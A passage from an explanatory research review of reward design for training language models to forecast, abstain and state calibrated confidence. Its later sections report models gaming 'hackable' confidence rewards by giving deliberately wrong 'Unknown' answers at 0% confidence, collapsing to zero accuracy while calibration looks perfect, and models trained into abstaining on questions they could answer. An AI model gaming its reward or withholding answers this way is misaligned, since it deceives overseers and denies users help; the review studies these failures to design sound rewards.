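| Training reward | Brier loss | Log reward | Calibration error | AUROC | Average tokens |
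|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.1648 | −0.519 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Log | 0.1653 | −0.513 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | −0.522 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | −0.527 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | −0.554 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |
| None (untrained) | 0.1861 | −0.559 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |

Training under any of the five rules helped. The Brier-trained model's loss was 0.021 below the untrained model's, with a 95% interval of 0.012 to 0.031. For Beta(8,8) the improvement was 0.013, with an interval of 0.001 to 0.026. These intervals come from resampling the test set 2,000 times and reflect the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

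The first four models' scores are much closer together. The Brier-trained and log-trained models differ by only 0.0005 on Brier loss, and all four are within 0.0032 of each other. When the researchers scored a single forecast per question instead of five, the Beta(2,8) model came first with 0.1653, followed by spherical with 0.1654 and Brier with 0.1655. Beta(8,8) was last among the trained models in both cases.

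If the weight function explained these results, each model should do best on the rule that trained it. This holds for Brier and log in the main evaluation, but not for the other three. The Brier-trained model had a better spherical score than the spherical-trained model, and a better Beta(8,8) score than the Beta(8,8)-trained model (−0.108 against −0.111). So Beta(8,8) seems to have been a poor training signal, rather than a good signal for a different goal. This is probably because only 27% of the training events happened, so many good forecasts were well below 50%, where Beta(8,8) has little weight. The researchers also used one learning rate for all the rewards, and a different one might have suited Beta(8,8) better.

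Answer length also complicates the comparison. The Beta(8,8) model wrote about seven times as much as the spherical model, so the runs used different amounts of computation over the same number of steps. The longest answers came from the worst of the trained models, so more writing did not always come with better forecasts.

### Bias, information and noise

Two forecasters can have the same Brier loss for different reasons. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) separates three sources of error and illustrates them with a game in which someone tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters give the probability of two heads.

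A forecaster who sees neither toss should always say 25%, which gives an average Brier loss of 0.188. One who sees the first toss says 50% after heads and 0% after tails. These forecasts vary with the outcome, so they contain *information*, and the loss falls to 0.125. *Bias* is a consistent error in one direction. A forecaster who sees neither toss and wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time always says 36%, for a loss of 0.200. *Noise* is variation unrelated to the outcome. A forecaster who mistakes an unrelated coin toss for the first toss also switches between 0% and 50%, but has a loss of 0.250.

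Nobody can tell from one forecast of a real event how much of the error is noise, so the method applies a statistical model to many forecasts. The model assumes that an event happens when a hidden quantity, the sum of all the relevant signals, is above zero, and that the forecaster has an imperfect reading of this quantity. Bias is the average difference between the reading and the quantity, information is how much they vary together (their covariance), and noise is the rest of the reading's variation. The model also assumes that the quantity and the reading are normally distributed and that forecasters don't know about their own bias and noise.

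Turtel and colleagues used this method to split each trained model's improvement over the untrained one. The figures are percentages of the untrained model's estimated Brier loss, and a negative number means the forecasts got worse in that respect.

| Training reward | From less bias | From less noise | From more information | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.1 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 10.0 |
| Brier | 5.8 | 0.4 | 3.7 | 9.9 |
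| Beta(2,8) | 6.6 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 8.9 |
| Spherical | 6.4 | −0.4 | 2.2 | 8.1 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.7 | −1.6 | 3.7 | 5.8 |

Most of the improvement came from less bias, except under Beta(8,8), where better information contributed about as much. The Brier and log models improved by almost the same total, but the Brier model gained more information and the log model had a larger reduction in noise. Averaging several forecasts reduces noise, so it should help the Brier model more. Taking the median of five forecasts did lower the Brier model's loss by more, 0.0038 compared with 0.0026 for the log model.

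The models trained with the Brier and Beta(8,8) rules gained the most information and also wrote the longest answers. They may have extracted more from the articles because they reasoned for longer. The reward may have caused the longer reasoning, but each rule was run only once, so the difference could also be due to chance.

### Repeating the comparison

The researchers then trained the Brier and log models three times each, with different random seeds. The Brier reward lost its small lead, with an average Brier loss of 0.1662 against 0.1651 for the log reward. Single runs ranged from 0.1635 to 0.1682. The average AUROC was 0.7395 for both. The log reward was still better calibrated on average, with an error of 0.043 against 0.066, although its worst run (0.063) was less well calibrated than the best Brier run (0.059).

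The Brier and log models also still differed in the kind of error they made. The Brier models had more information, and the log models had less noise and less bias. Under the statistical model, the probability of each of these differences is above 99.9%, but that figure depends on the model's assumptions and on three runs per rule, all tested on the same questions.

A second experiment had the opposite result on overall accuracy. Ye and colleagues used each of the two rewards to train GLM-4.5-Air, an open model that searched a news archive before forecasting. Their losses are higher because many questions had many possible answers, and they used Brier's original scale of 0 to 2. Without standard-deviation normalisation, the Brier-trained model did better on both measures, with a Brier loss of 0.673 against 0.687 and a log reward of −1.515 against −1.542.

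Part of that gap comes from unusable answers, each of which received the worst possible score. Out of 3,188 answers, the log-trained model gave 13 unusable ones and the Brier-trained model gave 3. The ten extra failures account for roughly 0.004 of the 0.014 gap in Brier loss and more than half of the gap in log reward. Each reward also had only one run. Together, the two experiments give no good reason to expect either rule to produce more accurate forecasts in general, though the three-seed check gives some evidence that the log reward improves calibration.

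### Matching the rule to the use

For ordinary questions about news and politics, the Brier reward is a sensible default. It needs no floor, no single event can dominate the updates, and it gives equal weight to users with different thresholds. If users will act on one forecast at a time, the log reward's lower noise is an advantage. If the developer can sample several forecasts and combine them, noise matters less and the Brier model's extra information matters more.

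Rare disasters are the strongest reason to use the log reward. Suppose a precaution costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 500, so it is worth taking when the chance of disaster exceeds 0.2%. If a model forecasts 0.1% when the chance is 1%, the user will skip the precaution, and the Brier reward for correcting the error is so small that random variation in the samples could easily hide it. The log reward gives a stronger incentive to correct it, provided that the floor is well below 0.2%. A floor of 0.01% would allow penalties of up to 9.2, though, so training may be less stable. The designer also needs enough data, because no scoring rule can make up for a training set with almost no disasters. Among 1,000 events with a 1% chance, only about ten will happen.

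A beta rule makes sense when the important threshold is known and is not extreme. A health service that investigates every case with more than a 12.5% chance of serious illness could use Beta(2,8), whose weight peaks there. For decisions near even odds, such as which of two candidates to back, the Brier reward trained a better model than Beta(8,8) did, even by the Beta(8,8) score, although Beta(8,8) concentrates its weight around 50%. A milder rule such as Beta(2,2) might work better. It also peaks at 50%, but its weight at 10% is still 36% of the peak. Turtel and colleagues did not test it. Their results give no particular reason to choose the spherical reward, which is bounded like the Brier reward and did slightly worse in the main evaluation.

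The rule used for training doesn't have to be the one used to compare the finished models. Researchers often find that the choice hardly affects their conclusions, but Merkle and Steyvers point out in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule* that these researchers usually try only a few popular rules. The conclusions varied greatly when a wider family of rules was applied to forecasts of world events. Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend plotting a Murphy curve, which shows the average loss at every decision threshold. If one forecaster's curve is lower everywhere, that forecaster is better under every proper rule. This was true of the US weather agency's solar flare forecasts compared with the Korean agency's. If the curves cross, the buyer has to decide which thresholds matter.

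## Setting penalties for wrong answers and credit for abstaining

Some systems let a model say "I don't know" instead of answering. The simplest reward for such a system is 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty for a wrong answer. The size of the penalty determines how confident the model must be before answering is worthwhile.

Let p be the model's belief that its answer is right, and suppose the designer wants it to answer only when p exceeds a threshold t. A penalty of t/(1 − t) does this, because answering then has an expected reward of

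p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected reward for answering is positive when p is above t and negative when p is below it, while abstaining always earns 0. C. K. Chow published the rule in 1970, in a study of recognition systems that could reject a case instead of classifying it. The table shows the expected reward for answering at three levels of belief.

| Threshold | Penalty | 40% belief | 70% belief | 95% belief |
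|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.20 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 75% | 3 | −1.40 | −0.20 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 9 | −5.00 | −2.00 | 0.50 |

A model that is 70% sure should answer when the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 and abstain when it is 3 or 9. With no penalty, it should always answer, because any chance of being right is worth more than the 0 it gets for abstaining. It should even guess a stranger's birthday, with a chance of about 1 in 365 of being right.

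A designer can get the same behaviour by giving 1 point for a right answer, t points for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. If abstaining earns 0.75 points, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

### Tests that reward guessing

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026; preprint September 2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that the lack of penalties for wrong answers helps explain why language models state falsehoods confidently. Only one of the ten benchmarks they reviewed from influential leaderboards gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Developers use benchmark scores to choose data, training methods and finished models, so a test that favours guessing can produce models that guess, even though the benchmark isn't itself a training reward.

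On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini was more accurate, although it made almost four times as many errors. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, o4-mini would score −0.56 and GPT-5-mini −0.05. When both models were instructed to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, with 21.8% against 20.2%, so its lower accuracy in the ordinary test came from abstaining.

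### Stating the penalty in the question

The right penalty depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity of an elevator. They propose "open-rubric" tests, which show the scoring rule with each question. A model can then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when they carry a large one.

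In February 2026 they tried this on SimpleQA with four leading models of the time. They compared each model's ordinary answers with a simple method for reducing errors, in which the model answers twice, judges whether the answers agree, and abstains if they don't. Each cell below gives the average score for ordinary answers, then the average score with the agreement check.

| Model | Scoring not stated, penalty 0 | Scoring not stated, penalty 1 | Scoring stated, penalty 0 | Scoring stated, penalty 1 |
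|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 / 0.61 | 0.43 / 0.52 | 0.71 / 0.73 | 0.46 / 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 / 0.42 | 0.05 / 0.28 | 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.18 / 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 / 0.36 | 0.02 / 0.21 | 0.49 / 0.51 | 0.22 / 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 / 0.34 | 0.07 / 0.14 | 0.46 / 0.47 | 0.14 / 0.17 |

The first column is ordinary accuracy, which the check lowers for every model. The gap between the first two columns is the error rate. For GPT-5, the check cut errors from about 44% of questions to 14%, but it also cut right answers from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

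When the instructions stated the scoring, the check helped in all eight comparisons. At penalty 0, though, abstaining is pointless, so the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead. The gains there show a small benefit from a second attempt and provide little evidence about abstention.

Stating a penalty of 1 also improved the ordinary answers, most of all for Grok 4. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models averaged below 0 without the check, even though the instructions stated the scoring and never answering would have earned 0. The models still answered too many questions on which their chance of being right was below the threshold. Kalai and colleagues also concede that tests without stated penalties are closer to ordinary use, because people rarely put a confidence threshold in a prompt.

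### From thresholds to probabilities

A single threshold reveals little about a model's belief. If the model answers when the threshold is 75%, its belief should be above 75%, but it receives the same reward whether that belief is 76% or 99%. If it abstains, the user learns only that its belief is below 75%.

This is a particular problem for yes-or-no forecasts. A forecaster can always choose the likelier side, so the probability it assigns to its own answer is never below 50%, and a penalty of 1 or less gives it no reason to abstain. With a penalty of 3, it should say "yes" above 75%, say "no" below 25%, and abstain in between, even though a user may badly want to know whether the probability is 30% or 70%.

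A scorer can narrow down a forecaster's belief by asking the same question with several thresholds. Suppose the thresholds are 50%, 75% and 90%, and the scorer adds up the rewards. A forecaster who is 80% sure does best by answering at the first two and abstaining at the third, for an expected total of 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. Answering at all three would earn 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 13 = −0.2. If the forecaster makes the best choices, the scorer can tell that the belief lies between 75% and 90%.

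More thresholds give a narrower bracket, but nobody has to ask the question hundreds of times. The scorer can ask once for an answer and a confidence c, and count this as answering at every threshold below c and abstaining at every threshold above it. If threshold t has weight w(t), the weighted rewards add up to

reward for a right answer = ∫ w(t) dt, from 0 to c

reward for a wrong answer = −∫ w(t) · t/(1 − t) dt, from 0 to c

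The honest confidence is the best one. Raising c slightly means answering at one more threshold, which changes the expected reward at the rate

w(c) · (p − c)/(1 − c)

This is positive until c reaches p and negative after that. If every threshold has some weight, any confidence other than p earns less. Tan and colleagues prove that these rewards also give a model no reason to answer wrongly on purpose.

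With w(t) = 2(1 − t), the integrals are easy:

right answer: ∫ 2(1 − t) dt = 2c − c² = 1 − (1 − c)²

wrong answer: −∫ 2t dt = −c²

This is the Brier reward for the stated confidence, plus 1 if the answer is right. The factor w(c)/(1 − c) in the rate formula is then 2 at every confidence level, which matches the Brier rule's constant weight.

Equal weights, w(t) = 1, give c for a right answer and c + log(1 − c) for a wrong one, which falls without limit as c approaches 100%. This happens because the penalty is 99 at a threshold of 99% and keeps growing as the threshold rises. Weights of 2(1 − t) shrink fast enough to keep the total bounded.

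### Training with a fixed penalty

The simplest way to use a penalty in training is to keep it fixed. *TruthRL* (2025) reports that a penalty of 1 preserved a meaningful amount of abstention, while a correctness reward reduced it almost to zero.

*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two rewards on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, using the NaturalQuestions dataset. It also tested its own method, KARL, which rewards abstaining only if none of the sampled answers to a question is right. The first three columns below are the paper's percentages, and the last two are scores per 100 questions, calculated from those percentages with penalties of 1 and 3 points for each wrong answer.

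| Training | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only a prompt | 38.7 | 6.0 | 55.3 | −16.6 | −127.2 |
| Correctness reward | 56.3 | 0.0 | 43.7 | 12.6 | −74.8 |
| Fixed penalty of 1 | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 | 23.4 | 0.4 |
| KARL | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 | 26.0 | −7.4 |

The fixed penalty cut wrong answers from 43.7% to 11.5%, but it also lowered accuracy by 21 points. Some of that loss was unnecessary even under the fixed penalty's scoring rule, because the KARL model scores higher at a penalty of 1.

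However, KARL's reward would work badly for yes-or-no forecasts. When the samples are split between "yes" and "no", some of them must be right, so the reward always penalizes abstaining on those questions.

The table also supports the main objection to fixed penalties, that they build one attitude to risk into the model. The correctness-trained model is best for a user who doesn't mind errors, KARL is best at a penalty of 1, and the model trained with a fixed penalty is best at 3. At a penalty of 9, a user would do better with a model that never answered. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that the credit for abstaining controls the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers.

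Users may not know how confident a model must be before it answers rather than abstains. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) estimates that GPT-4o abstained as if it had a confidence threshold of about 77%, although nobody had given it one. That threshold might suit a student checking a date, but it's too low for someone checking a drug dose.

### When a model stops answering

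A fixed penalty can also lead a model to abstain too often. Gao and colleagues describe this "abstention trap" in models trained with GRPO. Early in training, many groups of samples contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Abstaining scores above the average in every such group, so the model learns to abstain more. If it eventually abstains in all its samples, they all earn 0 and the reward has no further effect.

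Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, reproduced a collapse of this kind without GRPO. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small open model, on a mix of easy and hard trivia questions on which answering everything would lose points. Its median probability of answering, across 500 easy questions that weren't in the training set, fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten updates in all three runs. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right about 95% of the time.

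Training on the hard questions caused this by making "I don't know" more probable. The same weights handle every question, so the change spread to the easy ones. In a control run with the reward signal removed from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000.

Recovery is slow because a model that rarely answers rarely receives the rewards that would train it to answer more. The reward's effect on the decision to answer is proportional to the probability of answering times the probability of abstaining. That product is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand. Developers often add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, but Che and colleagues prove that the usual version's pull back toward that model weakens by the same factor. A larger model with 7 billion parameters did recover in their single run, but only after more than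 6,000 updates.

The collapse happens only if answering every training question would lose points on average, and Che and colleagues suggest that the data in *TruthRL* may not have met this condition. They also warn that standard-deviation normalisation can erase the chosen penalty. If only one sample in a group answers and the others abstain, dividing by the standard deviation gives a wrong answer the same influence whether the penalty was 1 or 9. The effective confidence threshold for answering then moves to 50%.

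### Training on all thresholds at once

One response to the fixed-penalty objection is to vary the confidence threshold during training and tell the model its value. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on mathematics problems. They aimed for *behavioural calibration*, meaning that the model answers when its confidence reaches the user's threshold and abstains otherwise. For each training problem, they drew a threshold at random, stated it in the prompt and applied the matching penalty.

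The trained model abstained about as often whatever threshold the prompt stated, and it often abstained too much even at a threshold of 0%, where wrong answers carried no penalty. The researchers blame the noise from sampling thresholds. The excessive abstention also resembles the collapse that Che and colleagues describe.

Wu and colleagues then had the model state a confidence with every answer, and rewarded it with the average reward over thresholds. Before averaging, they rescaled the scheme to give 1 for a right answer, 2t − 1 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which doesn't change the best choice at any threshold. Averaging this version with equal weights gives the same reward as averaging the original with weights w(t) = 2(1 − t). They also tried concentrating the weights on thresholds near 0% and 100%, which produces a form of the log reward.

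The table shows results on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems. The calibration error is a smoothed version of the usual one. For the last column, the researchers totalled right and wrong answers over all thresholds, then divided the ratio of right to wrong by what it would have been if the model had always answered.

| Model and training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Improvement in right-to-wrong ratio |
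|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no further training | 29.1% | 0.632 | 0.715 | 1.1 times |
| Correctness reward | 36.1% | 0.560 | 0.786 | 1.1 times |
| Equal weights | 39.5% | 0.177 | 0.902 | 2.2 times |
| Weights near 0% and 100% | 36.4% | 0.174 | 0.854 | 3.0 times |
| GPT-5, for comparison | 68.0% | 0.160 | 0.706 | 1.2 times |

Both averaged rewards made the stated confidence far more informative than the correctness reward did, without lowering accuracy. GPT-5 solved many more problems, but its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well.

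Wu and colleagues got another good confidence estimate with almost no extra work, from the network that PPO uses to predict the reward. When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minimizing that network's squared error amounts to minimizing a Brier loss. Its predictions had a calibration error of only 0.061 on BeyondAIME.

The skill transferred only partly to other subjects. On SimpleQA, the model trained with equal weights had a lower calibration error than the original (0.459 against 0.821) and a higher AUROC (0.704 against 0.561). Wu and colleagues conclude that calibration is a skill that generalizes, but the absolute numbers are poor. The model answered only 5.8% of the questions correctly. With a threshold of 50%, it made the right choice between answering and abstaining on 54% of questions, while always abstaining would have been right on 94%. It must therefore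 have given wrong answers with a stated confidence of 50% or more on at least 40% of the questions.

Che and colleagues also recommend having the model answer every training question with a confidence and applying the threshold only at deployment. On their trivia mixture, the share of easy questions that the 1.5-billion-parameter model would answer rose from 47% to about 80%, and its Brier loss fell from 0.27 to 0.22. The confidence in these runs came from a small readout of the model's internal state, so the results don't show that the model would state it equally well in words.

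The designer must still choose weights for the average, but this choice doesn't impose an attitude to risk, because the model still scores best by reporting its honest confidence. A user can apply a threshold of 50% to one question and 99% to the next without retraining the model. A service operator can also hide answers whose confidence is below a threshold, which Kalai and colleagues think may be preferable when users ignore low-confidence warnings.

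## Rewarding an answer together with its confidence

The Brier reward works for rain forecasts because the forecaster can't choose whether it rains. A model that answers an open question and states its confidence is forecasting whether its own answer is right, and it can easily make that answer wrong. Under the Brier reward alone, a nonsense answer with a confidence of 0% gets the highest score on every question. The log and spherical rewards have the same weakness because they also score only the stated confidence, and 0% is an honest confidence for a nonsense answer.

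A question such as "Will the bill pass by March?" avoids the problem by fixing the event in advance, unless the model can influence that event. For open questions, the designer has to add a reward for being right that is large enough relative to the scoring rule.

### When giving up earns more than trying

Suppose a model that tries to answer a question succeeds with probability p, and states p as its confidence. Its Brier reward then averages −p(1 − p), as for any honest forecast, and a correctness reward adds p to that. The expected rewards for honest effort are therefore:

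Brier alone: −p(1 − p)

Correctness plus Brier: p − p(1 − p) = p²

Correctness plus twice Brier: p − 2p(1 − p) = 2p² − p

Correctness plus log: p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)

A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0 under all four, so trying to answer correctly is worthwhile only when the expected reward is above 0.

| Chance of success | Brier alone | Correctness plus Brier | Correctness plus twice Brier | Correctness plus log |
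|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.00 | −0.19 |
| 70% | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Three of the four rewards are *hackable confidence rewards*, meaning that a deliberately wrong answer with low confidence can score higher than an honest attempt. With Brier alone, giving up in this way scores higher unless success is certain. With correctness plus twice Brier, it scores higher when the chance of success is below 50%, and with correctness plus log, the threshold is about 64.8%. Only correctness plus Brier always favours an honest attempt.

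As with abstention, a model can come across this loophole by chance during training, when one of its sampled answers to a hard question is "Unknown" with 0% confidence.

A hackable reward can also penalize learning. If the reward is correctness minus twice the Brier penalty, and a model's chance of success on some type of question rises from 10% to 20%, its expected reward falls from −0.08 to −0.12, even if it reports its confidence honestly throughout.

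### Training with correctness plus Brier

Damani and colleagues call their method RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. With y = 1 for a right answer, y = 0 for a wrong one, and c for the stated confidence, the reward is

y − (c − y)²

Averaging abstention penalties over all thresholds with weights 2(1 − t) gives this same reward. Damani and colleagues prove that, for any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the confidence equals the chance that the answer is right. They also prove that, among answers with honest confidence, the expected reward is highest for the one most likely to be right.

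The correctness reward doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so only the Brier part affects which confidence is best, and it makes the honest one best. If the stated confidence is honest, an answer with probability p of being correct gets an average reward of p², which rises with p.

The same argument shows how large the reward for being right must be under other scoring rules. Call it λ. If the chance of success rises slightly and the confidence rises with it, the expected reward changes at the rate

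λ − (loss if right − loss if wrong)

where both losses are those for a confidence of p. For the Brier rule, the difference in brackets is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p. It never exceeds 1, so λ = 1 is enough. For the log rule, the difference is log((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no finite λ is enough. Clipping the confidence at 0.1% limits the difference to about 6.9, and a designer who wants to use the log rule could therefore clip it there and give 6.9 points for a right answer.

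To test RLCR, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often lack evidence. The model wrote its reasoning and an answer, then an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer and its confidence in that answer. The researchers used GRPO without standard-deviation normalisation.

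They compared the result with the model they had trained on correctness alone. They also tried adding separate confidence estimates to that model. For two of these, they trained another 7-billion-parameter model to read the question and the solution and predict whether the answer was right. For a third, they trained a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the answering model's internal state. The HotpotQA test questions kept both relevant paragraphs. The last three columns are averages over six other datasets.

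| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Other datasets: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| with classifier trained on log loss | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| with classifier trained on Brier loss | 63.0% | 0.09 | 0.65 | 53.9% | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| with linear probe | 63.0% | 0.10 | 0.55 | 53.9% | 0.38 | 0.53 |
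| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration, and the 0.9-point drop in HotpotQA accuracy is within the sampling error of a 1,000-question test. However, its stated confidence improved less at separating right answers from wrong ones than the calibration error suggests. A model that was right 62.1% of the time and always stated 62.1% confidence would have a Brier loss of 0.235, compared with 0.21 for RLCR.

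The better classifier came close to RLCR on HotpotQA, but it requires running a second large model and was worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones on unfamiliar datasets. On mathematics problems, the classifiers had the same calibration error as RLCR (0.10) and a higher AUROC (0.78, compared with 0.67).

RLCR caught up on mathematics when the researchers first trained the model on 500 solutions with uncertainty analyses by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. Its AUROC rose to 0.78, but accuracy on other subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number as its final answer. Adding a short warning about this to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%.

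Most of RLCR's benefit comes from the reward rather than the written analysis. When the researchers prompted the correctness-trained model to write the same kind of analysis, its HotpotQA calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they prompted the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its error rose from 0.03 to 0.09, and its responses were less than half as long.

The error of 0.21 on other datasets is still large. The researchers also sampled several answers to the same question and added up the confidences of the different ones. On unfamiliar datasets, the total often exceeded 100%, although only one answer could be right.

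### A test for hackable rewards

Tan and colleagues extend the theory to any reward that depends on the confidence and on whether the answer is right. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer given with confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. They require three things of a reward that can't be gamed. First, f must rise and g must fall as c rises. Second, reporting the honest confidence must give the highest expected reward. Third, when the confidence is honest, the expected reward must rise with the answer's chance of being right, a condition they call "best effort".

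If the other two conditions hold, best effort requires only that a right answer earn at least as much as a wrong one at a confidence just above 0%. This is enough because the expected reward for honesty rises with p at the rate f(p) − g(p). Since f rises and g falls, this gap is smallest near 0%, so it can't be negative at higher confidences unless it is negative there.

With the Brier reward alone, a right answer given with 0% confidence scores −1 and a wrong one scores 0, so the reward fails because the wrong answer scores higher. Correctness plus twice the Brier reward gives the same two scores and also fails. Correctness plus the Brier reward gives 0 in both cases, which just passes. A larger reward for right answers would leave some margin.

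The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with each kind of reward. One dataset was a version of HotpotQA with two sources per question removed at random. Questions that lost relevant sources are harder, because the model has to rely on what it learned in training. BigMath and DeepMath are collections of math problems. The table shows accuracy after training.

| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard |
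|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 32.3% | 41.9% |
| Correctness plus Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 31.2% | 39.8% |
| Correctness plus 0.19 × log | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% | 31.4% | 42.6% |
| Correctness plus twice Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 31.9% | 0.0% |
| Correctness plus log | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 27.5% | 0.0% |
| Brier alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

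On HotpotQA, the results match the theory closely. Training with correctness plus twice Brier eliminated about a sixth of the right answers to easy questions and more than half of those to hard ones, where giving up is better rewarded. Training with correctness plus log, which has the higher threshold for trying, lowered accuracy more. Some models trained with hackable rewards answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence.

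The third row shows that a designer can make the log rule safe by reducing its weight. Multiplying it by 0.19 has the same effect as raising the reward for a right answer to 5.3, which is enough for any confidence above about 0.5%. The model couldn't state a lower confidence because the scorer converted its lowest possible report to roughly that figure.

The mathematics results are harder to explain. Correctness plus twice Brier did almost no harm on hard BigMath problems, although the model solved only about a third of them and could have earned more by giving up. On DeepMath, the same reward reduced accuracy to zero. Tan and colleagues leave the question of when gaming occurs to future work. Until that is known, a designer can't conclude from one successful run that a hackable reward is safe.

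Damani and colleagues also got mixed results with correctness plus log. In a toy task, Qwen2.5-7B was given up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next one. After training with correctness plus log, it gave an invalid answer with 0% confidence nearly every time, while the model trained with correctness plus Brier was right 34.4% of the time. But on HotpotQA, the model trained with correctness plus log reached 59.5% accuracy, and the researchers saw no sign of gaming. They could have missed some, because every question came with the relevant paragraphs, and giving up increases the reward mainly when those are missing.

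Checking only calibration can also miss gaming. Damani and colleagues took the model that the correctness reward had brought to 63% accuracy and continued training it with the Brier reward alone. It began to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, so its accuracy fell to zero while its Brier loss and calibration error were both a perfect 0.00. Checking average accuracy as well would expose that collapse, but it might not reveal a model that gives such answers only to hard questions while improving on the rest. Tan and colleagues warn that overall accuracy can even rise in such a run.

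### Leaning towards overconfidence or underconfidence

Rewards that pass the test can still differ in how much they penalize overconfidence and underconfidence. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. Under correctness plus Brier, stating either 50% or 90% instead of 70% lowers the expected reward by 0.04. Tan and colleagues construct other rewards that penalize one error more than the other.

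Their rewards do this with weights that vary along the confidence scale, unlike the Brier rule's constant weight. The "Overconfidence-k" rewards use weights proportional to 1/(1 + kc), which fall as the confidence c rises, so overstating confidence loses less reward than understating it. The "Underconfidence-k" rewards reverse this with weights proportional to 1/(1 + k(1 − c)). The reward at the far end, which Tan and colleagues call the Brier-log hybrid, results from averaging abstention penalties with equal weights.

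| Reward | Loss from stating 50% instead of 70% | Loss from stating 90% instead of 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.024 | 0.018 |
| Correctness plus Brier | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.049 | 0.081 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.047 | 0.130 |

The correctness reward penalizes neither error, but it stands at the overconfident end because Overconfidence-k approaches it as k grows.

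In most experiments, the trained models' errors followed this order. On BigMath, the correctness-trained model was the most overconfident, and the Overconfidence-1000 model was slightly less so. The models trained with correctness plus Brier and with the hybrid were both well calibrated. The exception was Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, where many answers had an invalid format.

A perfectly trained model would be honest under all of these rewards except the correctness reward, so the choice among the others matters only for the errors that remain after training. A designer who considers overconfidence more harmful than underconfidence could choose a reward from the lower half of the table. But this may reduce accuracy. On easy DeepMath problems, Qwen2.5-3B reached 53% with the correctness reward, 51% with correctness plus Brier and only 33% with the hybrid. One possible reason is that the hybrid gives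 less reward for attempting difficult questions. At a 30% chance of success, an honest attempt earns an average of 0.05 under the hybrid and 0.09 under correctness plus Brier.

### Encouraging guesses on hard questions

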